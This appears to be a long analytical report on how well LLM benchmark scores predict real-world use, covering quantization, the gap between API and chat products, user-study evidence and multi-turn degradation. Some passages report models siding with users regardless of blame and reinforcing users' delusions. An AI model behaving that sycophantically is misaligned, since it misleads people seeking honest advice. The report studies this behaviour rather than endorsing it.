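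| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.4 → 84.5 | 94.7 → 94.6 | 81.7 → 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0 → 80.6 | 82.1 → 83.7 | 87.8 → 89.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 → 74.1 | 84.5 → 81.4 | 69.5 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 → 71.0 | 76.0 → 72.0 | 79.3 → 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.1 → 35.5 | 59.3 → 45.3 | 50.6 → 22.6 |

The two largest models lost almost nothing. The next two lost a few points in maths. They also solved three to five fewer of the 164 programming problems, a difference that could easily be chance.

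DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 16 billion parameters, lost more than half its programming score. The same model scored 44.5% on HumanEval when compressed with bitsandbytes, also at 4 bits, so the method matters as well as the model. Ning and her co-authors did not run ARC, HellaSwag or MMLU, so their study can't show whether a default harness score would have revealed the problem.

The GSM8K figures in the table use flexible scoring, which counts a correct number wherever it appears in the reply. Strict scoring, which requires the standard answer format, can make quantization look far more harmful. With GPTQ, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 33.5% to 16.9% under strict scoring but only from 76.0% to 72.3% under flexible scoring. Most of the loss under strict scoring therefore came from how the model presented its answers.

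The evidence is most reassuring for 8-bit versions that round only the weights, and for 4-bit versions of large models on short tasks. It is less reassuring for small models. Von Rad and colleagues found that quantization could lower the school maths scores of models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters by up to 30%. Dong and colleagues found that, on some agent planning tasks, Qwen2.5-3B lost up to half its performance at 4 bits, while Qwen2.5-32B performed about as well as before.

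A large drop in the harness average is a good reason to reject a 4-bit version of a small model, or any pruned model. If the average holds steady, the engineer still needs to compare the compressed model's written replies with the original's before deploying it, using a few hundred requests like those users will send, in the languages they will use.

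## Whether API scores hold in chat products

Even engineers who read a model's written replies usually get them through an API or on a local machine. Most people use a chat interface, such as the ChatGPT website or the Claude app, which puts more software between them and the model. Because of that software, a score that accurately measures the model can be inaccurate for the product.

### What a chat product adds

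The main differences, simplified from a longer list by Wang and colleagues, are these:

| Layer | Chat interface | Plain API request |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Hidden text that the company writes and revises | Only what the developer sends |
| Routing | The company's software may choose which model replies | The developer names a model |
| Tools | The model may search the web without being asked | None unless the developer turns them on |
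| Memory | The product may add earlier chats or facts about the user | Only the messages sent |
| Settings | The company picks the randomness and amount of reasoning | The developer can often choose |
| Filters and display | The product may block or alter a reply, and adds formatting | The reply arrives as data |

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with hidden instructions, and updates to them don't apply to the API. Anthropic publishes the version it uses in some chats with web search off, but not the versions for other chats, including those with search on.

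Hidden instructions can make a product worse. In April 2026 Anthropic added a hidden instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to "keep final responses to 100 words or less". InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days and says that it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Testing the same models with plain API requests would not have revealed the problem.

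Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that OpenAI routes some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and that researchers cannot test this programmatically at scale.

### The same questions through both routes

The audit of commercial chatbots mentioned earlier, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, is the most thorough comparison of the two routes. They tested seven systems: GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three Claude models, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. Six of their nine tests came from Hugging Face's first leaderboard. The other three were BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes; AA-Omniscience, a set of expert-level factual questions; and AITA, which measures sycophancy.

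The researchers sent identical prompts to the API and the chat interface, five times each, and opened a new chat for every question. They turned off memory and personalisation, and disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's web search could not be turned off, so they added an instruction not to search to both its API and chat prompts. They sent the two versions of each prompt within seconds of each other, so an update between them was unlikely.

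The researchers also stripped the formatting from the replies and used the same marking procedure for both routes. One researcher checked 1,280 results, mostly replies marked wrong, and agreed with the program's reading of the answer 98.7% of the time. Marking errors are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than through the chat interface, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Replies through the API were also more consistent, with two runs of the same question both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% through the chat interface. Most of this 2.1-point difference came from ChatGPT, where the differences were 3.9 and 5.6 points. No other system had a difference above 1.6 points.

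The accuracy gap varied a great deal between tests:

| Test | API accuracy | Chat interface accuracy | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.32 |
| HellaSwag | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.75 |
| MMLU | 94.7 | 93.2 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 98.7 | 97.0 | 0.07 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 89.1 | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | 93.8 | 88.5 | 0.50 |
| BBQ | 93.3 | 91.1 | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | 49.9 | 46.0 | 0.96 |
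| AITA (higher means less sycophantic) | 79.1 | 67.2 | 0.50 |

AITA has by far the largest gap. The average gap on the six leaderboard tests alone is about 2.2 points, and the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag are small enough to be due to chance.

One result also strongly affects the WinoGrande figure. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT. The gap varied widely across the five runs, with a standard error of 4.9 points, so something may have gone wrong in only some of them. The other six systems lost about three points on average.

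### Whether the order of the systems survives

The mean rank correlation between API and chat product scores was 0.52, which suggests that API rankings only partly carry over. The correlation was lowest where the systems had similar scores. On MMLU, all the scores lay between about 92 and 96%, a difference of about four questions out of the 96 used. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12 to 63%, the correlation was 0.96.

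Two models can change rank between the API and a chat product even when the new leader's advantage is very small. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API. In the Claude app, Sonnet lost that advantage and Haiku led by 89.0% to 88.3%, but this difference of about one question in 133 is too small to be meaningful.

With seven systems, only correlations above about 0.79 are unlikely to be due to chance, so most of the correlations for single tests are very imprecise. They would also be easier to interpret alongside the correlation between two separate sets of API runs, which would show how much the systems' ranking changes even when both sets of scores come from the API.

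Averaging the tests gives a steadier picture. These averages, calculated from the paper's results, cover the six leaderboard tests:

| System | API | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 95.3 | 90.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 94.1 | 90.4 |
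| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.5 | 92.7 |

The top four keep their order and the bottom three reverse, which gives a rank correlation of 0.86. With all nine tests combined, the correlation is 0.93. The mean correlation of 0.52 measures how well a ranking from one test carries over, and it understates how well a ranking from several tests does.

The order depends on how much the systems' losses differ:

```
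A's lead in the product = A's lead through the API − (A's loss − B's loss)
```

GPT-5.4 Thinking led Haiku by 1.8 points through the API. In the chat product, its score fell by 5.2 points and Haiku's by 0.9, so Haiku led by 2.6 points.

### Trying to reproduce the product through the API

If a few settings explained the gap, researchers could copy them and keep using the API. Wang and colleagues first tested whether the companies' hidden system prompts explained it. They added publicly circulated versions of these prompts, which may be incomplete or out of date, to the API requests for five of the systems.

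With the added instructions, agreement between API runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat interface's 94.8%. The paper's text gives the average absolute gap in accuracy between the API and the chat interface as 6.5 points without the instructions and 6.4 with them, but the figures in its table work out at 3.8 and 4.2. On either set of figures, the instructions didn't reliably reproduce the chat interface's scores.

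The API scores sometimes came very close to the app scores. Gemini 3 Flash Fast's WinoGrande score fell from 97.0% to 92.2%, almost exactly its score in the app. But on HellaSwag, GPT-5.3 Instant's score fell from 88.3% to 63.0%, while ChatGPT scored 91.3%.

On a more favourable reading of the paper's table, hidden instructions may account for part of the chat interfaces' overall loss. If gaps in opposite directions cancel, the chat interfaces scored an average of 3.4 points below the plain API but only about half a point below the API with added instructions. The added instructions only approximate the hidden ones, and much of the loss with them was on different tests from those where the chat interfaces lost points. The HellaSwag collapse also contributes to the small average gap, so this is only weak evidence.

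Changing the randomness of replies had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in one of eight cases, GPT-5.4 on HellaSwag, where scores varied by 2.2 points. But the researchers tested this only on BBQ and HellaSwag, so these settings could still explain some of the larger gaps on WinoGrande and AITA.

### ChatGPT with and without search

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (August 2026) compared ChatGPT with OpenAI's API in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, using 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety and harm. They used the logged-out version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-5.3 Instant, and the matching API model. All their prompts were zero-shot, unlike many in the larger study. They asked each question three times in ChatGPT and three times through the API, with web search on and off.

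The last two columns show the share of questions on which the three replies didn't all choose the same answer:

| Test and route | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | Inconsistent, search off | Inconsistent, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, API | 81.9% | 77.8% | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| BBQ, ChatGPT | 79.1% | 75.9% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, API | 88.5% | 80.6% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| SafetyBench, ChatGPT | 85.9% | 84.4% | 12.3% | 8.4% |

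With search off, the API was more accurate than ChatGPT by 2.8 points on BBQ and 2.6 on SafetyBench, although the BBQ difference could be chance. Search lowered accuracy in every case, and it lowered the API's SafetyBench score so much that ChatGPT scored higher. Whether search was on could therefore matter more than whether the question went to the API or ChatGPT. However, these questions rarely need outside information, and search would be more likely to help with questions about recent news.

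Randomly assigned answers may also have contributed to the SafetyBench gap. When Encarnación and colleagues couldn't tell which option a reply had chosen, they followed the test's usual procedure and assigned one at random. They did this for only 32 of 2,436 replies, but each of the four set-ups had just 609. If most of the 32 came from ChatGPT with search off, the random answers could account for much of the 2.6-point gap.

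The two studies also disagree about BBQ. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 2.5 points higher in ChatGPT than through the API, using the same API model name. They used paid accounts and a different sample of questions, and either could have affected the result. A gap of two or three points on one test may reverse from one study to the next.

Only six of the 4,812 replies were refusals, too few to compare. All six were on BBQ with search off, and no question led to a refusal on all three attempts. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if people can get past it by asking again. That would be a serious fault if it were common, but six refusals of multiple-choice questions are weak evidence about how ChatGPT handles dangerous requests.

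In repeated runs on BBQ with search off, an API reply and a ChatGPT reply chose different answers 13% of the time. Two API replies differed 8.9% of the time, and two ChatGPT replies differed 10% of the time. Most of the disagreement between the API and ChatGPT would therefore also appear if a user asked the same system twice.

### Larger differences in judgement and tone

The AITA test uses posts from people who ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Each post has a rewritten version that reverses the blame, and a model fails if it sides with the writer in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the Claude app. Someone seeking honest advice about a quarrel might well notice this difference, which ARC and HellaSwag scores could not have predicted.

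Kirgis and colleagues also found large differences in behaviour when they ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. Graders recorded nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, from GPT-4o through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT than through the API, though the difference was smaller. It behaved better than GPT-4o in both settings, so the API results ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the gap between them.

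The study reached the API through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (*Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, 2026) stopped using OpenRouter when its results differed by up to 10 points from those of the companies' own APIs. Part of the difference in GPT-4o's behaviour may therefore come from OpenRouter.

Scarso and colleagues asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnicity and migration from 0 to 100. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 gave it about 20 both through the API and on the web. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15 through the API and 36 on the web, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API and 5.5 on the web. Yet in both settings, all the models gave high ratings to a well-established statement about evolution and low ratings to a discredited one.

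One contested claim can't show how these products handle controversy in general, but the finding fits the AITA result and suggests that answers to settled factual questions carry over from the API to the chat product better than judgements do. The product can also change while the API stays the same. In early November 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web stopped ranging from 10 to 92 and settled between 70 and 75, with no documented change of version, while its API average remained 24.8.

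### What memory could add

The comparisons so far mostly left out memory, which many users have switched on. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts, including two MMLU questions about medicine, into their own accounts. The users' accounts gave more varied answers than repeated API calls did, and on one question the accounts produced all four options. But the researchers chose the MMLU questions because the API's answers to them already varied, so the effect would probably be smaller on most MMLU questions.

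Wang, Ho and Koyejo also simulated ten users by adding past conversations or a personal profile to 514 MMLU questions. One model's score could vary between simulated users by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. They conclude that personalisation could completely reorder such a ranking. That would require the same history to affect some models more than others.

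### How much 3.4 points matters

A loss of 3.4 points means about one more wrong answer in every 30 questions. Averaged over the nine tests, wrong answers rise from about 12 in 100 to 15. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day would struggle to notice the difference, but a company that answers 100,000 customer questions a month would make about 3,400 more mistakes if accuracy fell by the same amount on its questions.

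Wang and colleagues say that switching from the API to the chat interface can lower scores as much as going back a full model version. They base this on GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant, whose API scores differed by an average of 4.5 points, counting gains and losses alike. But the newer model scored lower on eight of the nine tests, so the gap between the two is a poor measure of what people gain from an upgrade.

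Differences between API and chat product scores matter more when systems rank closely. If two systems are one point apart on an API leaderboard, the evidence gives little reason to expect the same one to lead in the chat products. A ten-point lead on an average of several tests would probably hold there too.

Both studies marked written answers, so neither tests log-likelihood scoring. Anyone using a default harness score to predict how a chat product performs has to allow for the difference between log-likelihood and written scores, as well as the difference between API and product. These differences could add up or partly cancel, and no study here measures them together.

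The prompts also differed from ordinary chat messages, because Wang and colleagues put 25 solved examples before each ARC question and five before each MMLU question. The hidden instructions could matter more or less in longer, messier conversations.

If the API and the product run different versions of a model, some of the gap in their performance comes from the model rather than the software around it. The distinction matters to a researcher looking for the cause, but a buyer who relied on the API score would be misled either way.

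A company that builds its own product on an open model can more easily test whether scores hold in that product, because it knows the instructions, tools and filters and can keep the model version constant. It can send the same questions to the bare model and to the finished product and see which part of the software changes the answers.

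## Whether the tests resemble what users ask and do

A company that tests its finished product still has to choose the test questions. The five best-known default tests consist of school science questions, scenes to complete, small practical problems, sentences with a blank to fill in, and exam questions. Usage records show that much of what people ask models falls outside these categories.

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT use by topic and publishes the shares. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, quote the global figures, which appear here beside the nearest default test:

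| What people want | Share of ChatGPT use | Nearest default test |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | PIQA |
| Information | 22.0% | ARC and MMLU |
| Writing | 21.5% | None |
| Technical help | 8.5% | A few MMLU subjects, such as computer science |

HellaSwag and WinoGrande are missing from the table because people rarely ask a chatbot to pick the most likely ending to a passage or the noun that fits a blank. The tests also leave out images. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, at 7.8% of messages by mid-2026.

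Even PIQA only loosely resembles the "practical guidance" users ask for, which includes how-to advice, help with schoolwork and exercise tips, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. Someone who asks how to start running again after a knee injury wants a plan that suits them, whereas PIQA has the model rank two fixed solutions.

The mix of uses differs in other records. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, and OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use. Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with Claude, excluding Claude Code, by their main output. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* gives coding a 35% share in February 2026, but that figure is based on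 what people were working on. A request to explain why a program crashes could therefore count as coding in the February data and as an explanation in the June breakdown by output.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that Australian users in WildChat, a public collection of chats, asked for practical guidance 14.7% of the time, about half the global ChatGPT figure. No single set of test questions could match what all these groups of users ask.

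The exam questions resemble some of what users ask. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and about 20% were for coursework, nearly as many as for paid work. Most of the coursework was in science, technology and maths, so some students probably asked questions much like those in MMLU. The participants did paid tasks online and many were students, so coursework is probably less common among users in general.

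People also include their own circumstances when they ask questions. By early 2026, people mainly expressed feelings or reflections in about a fifth of these conversations, but almost all of the 400 such conversations that one researcher read also included a request. One person described a long-distance relationship at length before asking whether the age gap was acceptable in India. In the Indian data, 69% of these expressive conversations were in English, compared with 89% of those in which people wanted a task done. The default tests use tidy English questions with no personal history.

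### MMLU questions with a person in between

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) removed the difference in content by giving people the test questions themselves. They recruited 650 online workers and used 396 MMLU questions on conceptual physics, moral scenarios and three levels of maths. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with help from GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, to which they could write whatever they liked. They earned ten cents for every correct answer. Half of the participants tried each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat.

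The researchers also tested each model by itself. In one version, the model was given the full question and options and had to reply with a single letter. In the other, it could reply freely, and GPT-4o then extracted its answer. The table compares the model's accuracy in both versions with the accuracy of people who used the same model. The correlations, calculated on a subset of about 130 questions per model, show how well each method predicted which questions people would get right.

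| Model alone | Average gap from people's accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single letter, five solved examples | 21 points | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Free reply | 10 points | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Zero-shot single-letter scores did about as badly as those with examples. This study comes closest, of all those of people using models, to testing the default MMLU score, but it scored answers differently. The models wrote a letter 50 times per question, with some randomness, so a model that slightly favoured the right letter got only part of the credit, whereas letter scoring would have given it full credit.

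Three of the five subjects in ChatBench were maths, which probably widened the gap between single-letter scores and people's results. On HELM, which also asks for a single letter, GPT-4o scores 84% on MMLU overall but 48% on high school maths, where a model needs to write out its working. Single-letter scores might predict people's results better on history or law.

GPT-4o stayed ahead of Llama on average, but by much less. Its lead was 25 points when the models replied freely on their own, 9 points when people went straight to the chat and 5 points when they tried the question first. A simple model shows why a lead might shrink. Suppose that people accept the model's answer on a share w of questions and rely on themselves for the rest:

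```
accuracy together = w × (model's accuracy) + (1 − w) × (person's accuracy)
lead in use       = w × (lead on the test)
```

When a lead falls from 25 points to 9, w is 9/25, or 0.36. If w were the same for every model, the test would always rank them correctly, no matter how much it exaggerated the differences between them.

People using GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. People using Llama did worse than the model alone on 39% and better on 44%, partly because they noticed its mistakes. The loss was therefore greater with GPT-4o, the stronger model. Its lead was large enough that it stayed ahead, but a model with a lead of two or three points might not.

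Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself but that people using it got wrong. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, so most of these errors did not come from people rejecting good advice. In 69% of them, the person's first real message was not a close copy of the test question, and it often left out something the model needed. Across the whole study, only 34% of conversations followed the pattern implied by a benchmark, in which the person copies the question, the model answers and the person accepts the answer.

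The models still helped. Among people who tried each question first, 54% of wrong answers became right after the chat, and 10% of right answers became wrong. An assistant can therefore be useful even when the correlation with test scores is low.

### Members of the public and medical decisions

A larger study found no such benefit. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Each person had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind that choice. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model from Cohere that searched the web. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

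Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the correct course of action. Other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The last column below gives the 95% interval for the average number of relevant conditions people named.

| | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, mentioned in chat | Right action, model alone | Relevant conditions named by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
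| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | | | | 0.55–0.67 |

People using a model named at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, although the models alone did so in about 95%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which would be about 47% of cases if people using models did so in a third. All four groups chose the right course of action about equally often, 43% of the time overall, so GPT-4o's advantage when tested alone did not carry over to people's decisions.

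Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In 16 of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Two users described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

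To see whether a benchmark would have predicted these results, the researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

This is strong evidence against using an exam score to predict how safely the public will use a model. It is weaker evidence about how models rank. The comparison had 30 points, but they came from three models and ten scenarios, so it mostly tested whether MedQA scores could predict which scenarios people would find hard. In the table, Command R+ ranked last when tested alone and first in conversation, but the margins of error in the conversations are wide enough for that to be chance. The MedQA prompts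 also included five solved examples, so the scores were not zero-shot.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Both studies suggest that models do worse when people leave out information. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured this in more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. They split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces, and another language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. In one maths problem, the simulated user says that a friend has sold his home and asks about the profit, then gives the purchase price, the repair costs and the rise in value in separate messages.

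Across six kinds of task, including programming, maths and summarising, the average score fell from 90% when models got the full instruction at once to 65% when they got it in pieces over several messages. The scoring was generous, since models could attempt an answer after every message and got credit for their best one. The paper's headline figure is a 39% drop, but the two averages imply a 28% drop, so the headline figure may be an average of the relative losses on separate tasks.

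Most of the damage was to consistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs with bad ones:

```
aptitude      = 90th percentile of the scores
unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile
```

Aptitude fell by 15%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and keep to it even after the user had supplied those details. When the models got the whole instruction at once, the more capable ones were also more reliable, but in the longer conversations all of them were very unreliable.

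The problem persists in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a rerun in which the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and to 10–20% for some models on Python programming.

Real users could fare better or worse than these simulated ones. People sometimes correct a model's wrong assumptions, but *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users were passive and did not. However, Laban expects larger losses with people who change their minds halfway through a conversation.

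In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each of which lost at least 31% of its maths performance when a problem was split across several messages. The training taught the models to wait or ask for missing details, then answer as they would have answered the complete question. Afterwards the models reached 92 to 100% of their original single-message performance on split problems, while their other single-message abilities barely changed. This suggests that harness scores based on single-message tests could miss a large improvement in how models handle conversations.

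A default harness run would therefore probably give the model similar scores before and after this training, even though the trained version handles a problem described a bit at a time far better. Chen and colleagues tested it only with simulated users, so it is unknown how much real users would benefit.

### What other benchmarks measure about interaction

Adding newer benchmarks to the harness average would help only if they measured these abilities. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues checked whether benchmarks do in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (May 2026). Two outside coders read the papers behind ten influential benchmarks and one test of LLM judges, and scored each from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of interaction. These included whether a benchmark tests how a model handles unclear requests, keeps track of earlier messages or repairs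 misunderstandings.

None of the 11 benchmarks measured whether a reply helps the user check it, for example by citing evidence or showing where the model is unsure. Only one got any credit, and only partial credit, for measuring whether users can steer how the model works. Four of the other 10 were designed for interaction, but each covered a different part of it.

The coders then added five more tests, including MMLU-Pro, and found that none of these covered checking or steering either. MMLU-Pro scored zero on seven of the eight aspects. The audit did not include the default harness tests, but a test in which the model writes nothing is unlikely to score higher than MMLU-Pro on most aspects.

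A test built from real user questions can still fail to resemble what users do. WildBench draws on more than a million real chats, but it scored zero on six aspects because it grades individual replies.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also argue from logic that a test of the model alone cannot reveal how a deployed system behaves:

```
B = f(M, S, C)
```

B is the system's behaviour, M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the setting, including the users. Two clinics could run the same model and get different behaviour because one passes questions straight to it and the other makes it ask about allergies first.

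So M alone cannot determine B. But as with chat products, a ranking of models could still hold if the surroundings affected every model equally.

The paper has some evidence from 180 conversations that the same instruction can affect models differently. Adding an instruction to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00 on the two-point scale for that ability, but left GPT-4o at 0.33. This widened the gap between the two models from 0.09 to 1.67 without changing their order. Such an effect could reverse the order of other models that start out close.

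Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their eight aspects come largely from research on how people use computers, and that other researchers might choose different ones. They also concede that tests of models alone are easier to repeat and compare. To address this, they propose fixing the surrounding software and instructions in a shared protocol, much as lm-eval fixes its prompts.

### What would show that the scores predict use anyway

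In principle, default scores could predict performance in use despite all these differences. ChatBench offers a little support for this, since GPT-4o did better than the other model both alone and with people. But the two models differ so much in strength that their order was easy to predict.

To support this reply, researchers would have to show that default lm-eval scores correlate, across many models, with the results people get when they use those models. They would have to assign people to models at random and mark what those people achieve, since votes on the models' responses don't measure that. The models would also need to be similar in age and, unlike those in the Llama 2 study, in size.

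The number of models matters more than the number of questions. For a correlation r across n models, the usual margin of error comes from this rule:

```
z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)],   95% margin on z ≈ 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)
```

If ten models gave a correlation of 0.6, the true value could be from about -0.05 to 0.89. With 30 models, the range would be 0.31 to 0.79. With three, as in the medical study, the rule can't narrow the range.

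A large lab or a well-funded university group could afford such a study. ChatBench used about 325 people per model and paid each between $5 and about $6. At that rate, thirty models would require nearly 10,000 people and roughly $50,000 to $60,000 in payments. A benchmark that passed would then have to predict how new models would rank before anyone tested them with users.

Simulated users would be cheaper than real people, but they are not yet good substitutes. In the medical study, they identified relevant conditions 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on each scenario were unrelated to real people's. Chang and colleagues did better by training a simulator on their recorded conversations. Its results correlated with people's accuracy on new questions at 0.63 and 0.65. However, its training conversations involved the same two models it was tested on, so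 it may not work for others.

The two studies with real people, ChatBench and the medical study, also used older models, from 2024. The usage figures run into 2026, and the rerun of the multi-turn test and the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 used fairly recent models, but in simulated or scripted conversations. Newer models may ask better questions when a patient leaves out a symptom, but a higher MedQA score would not show that they do.
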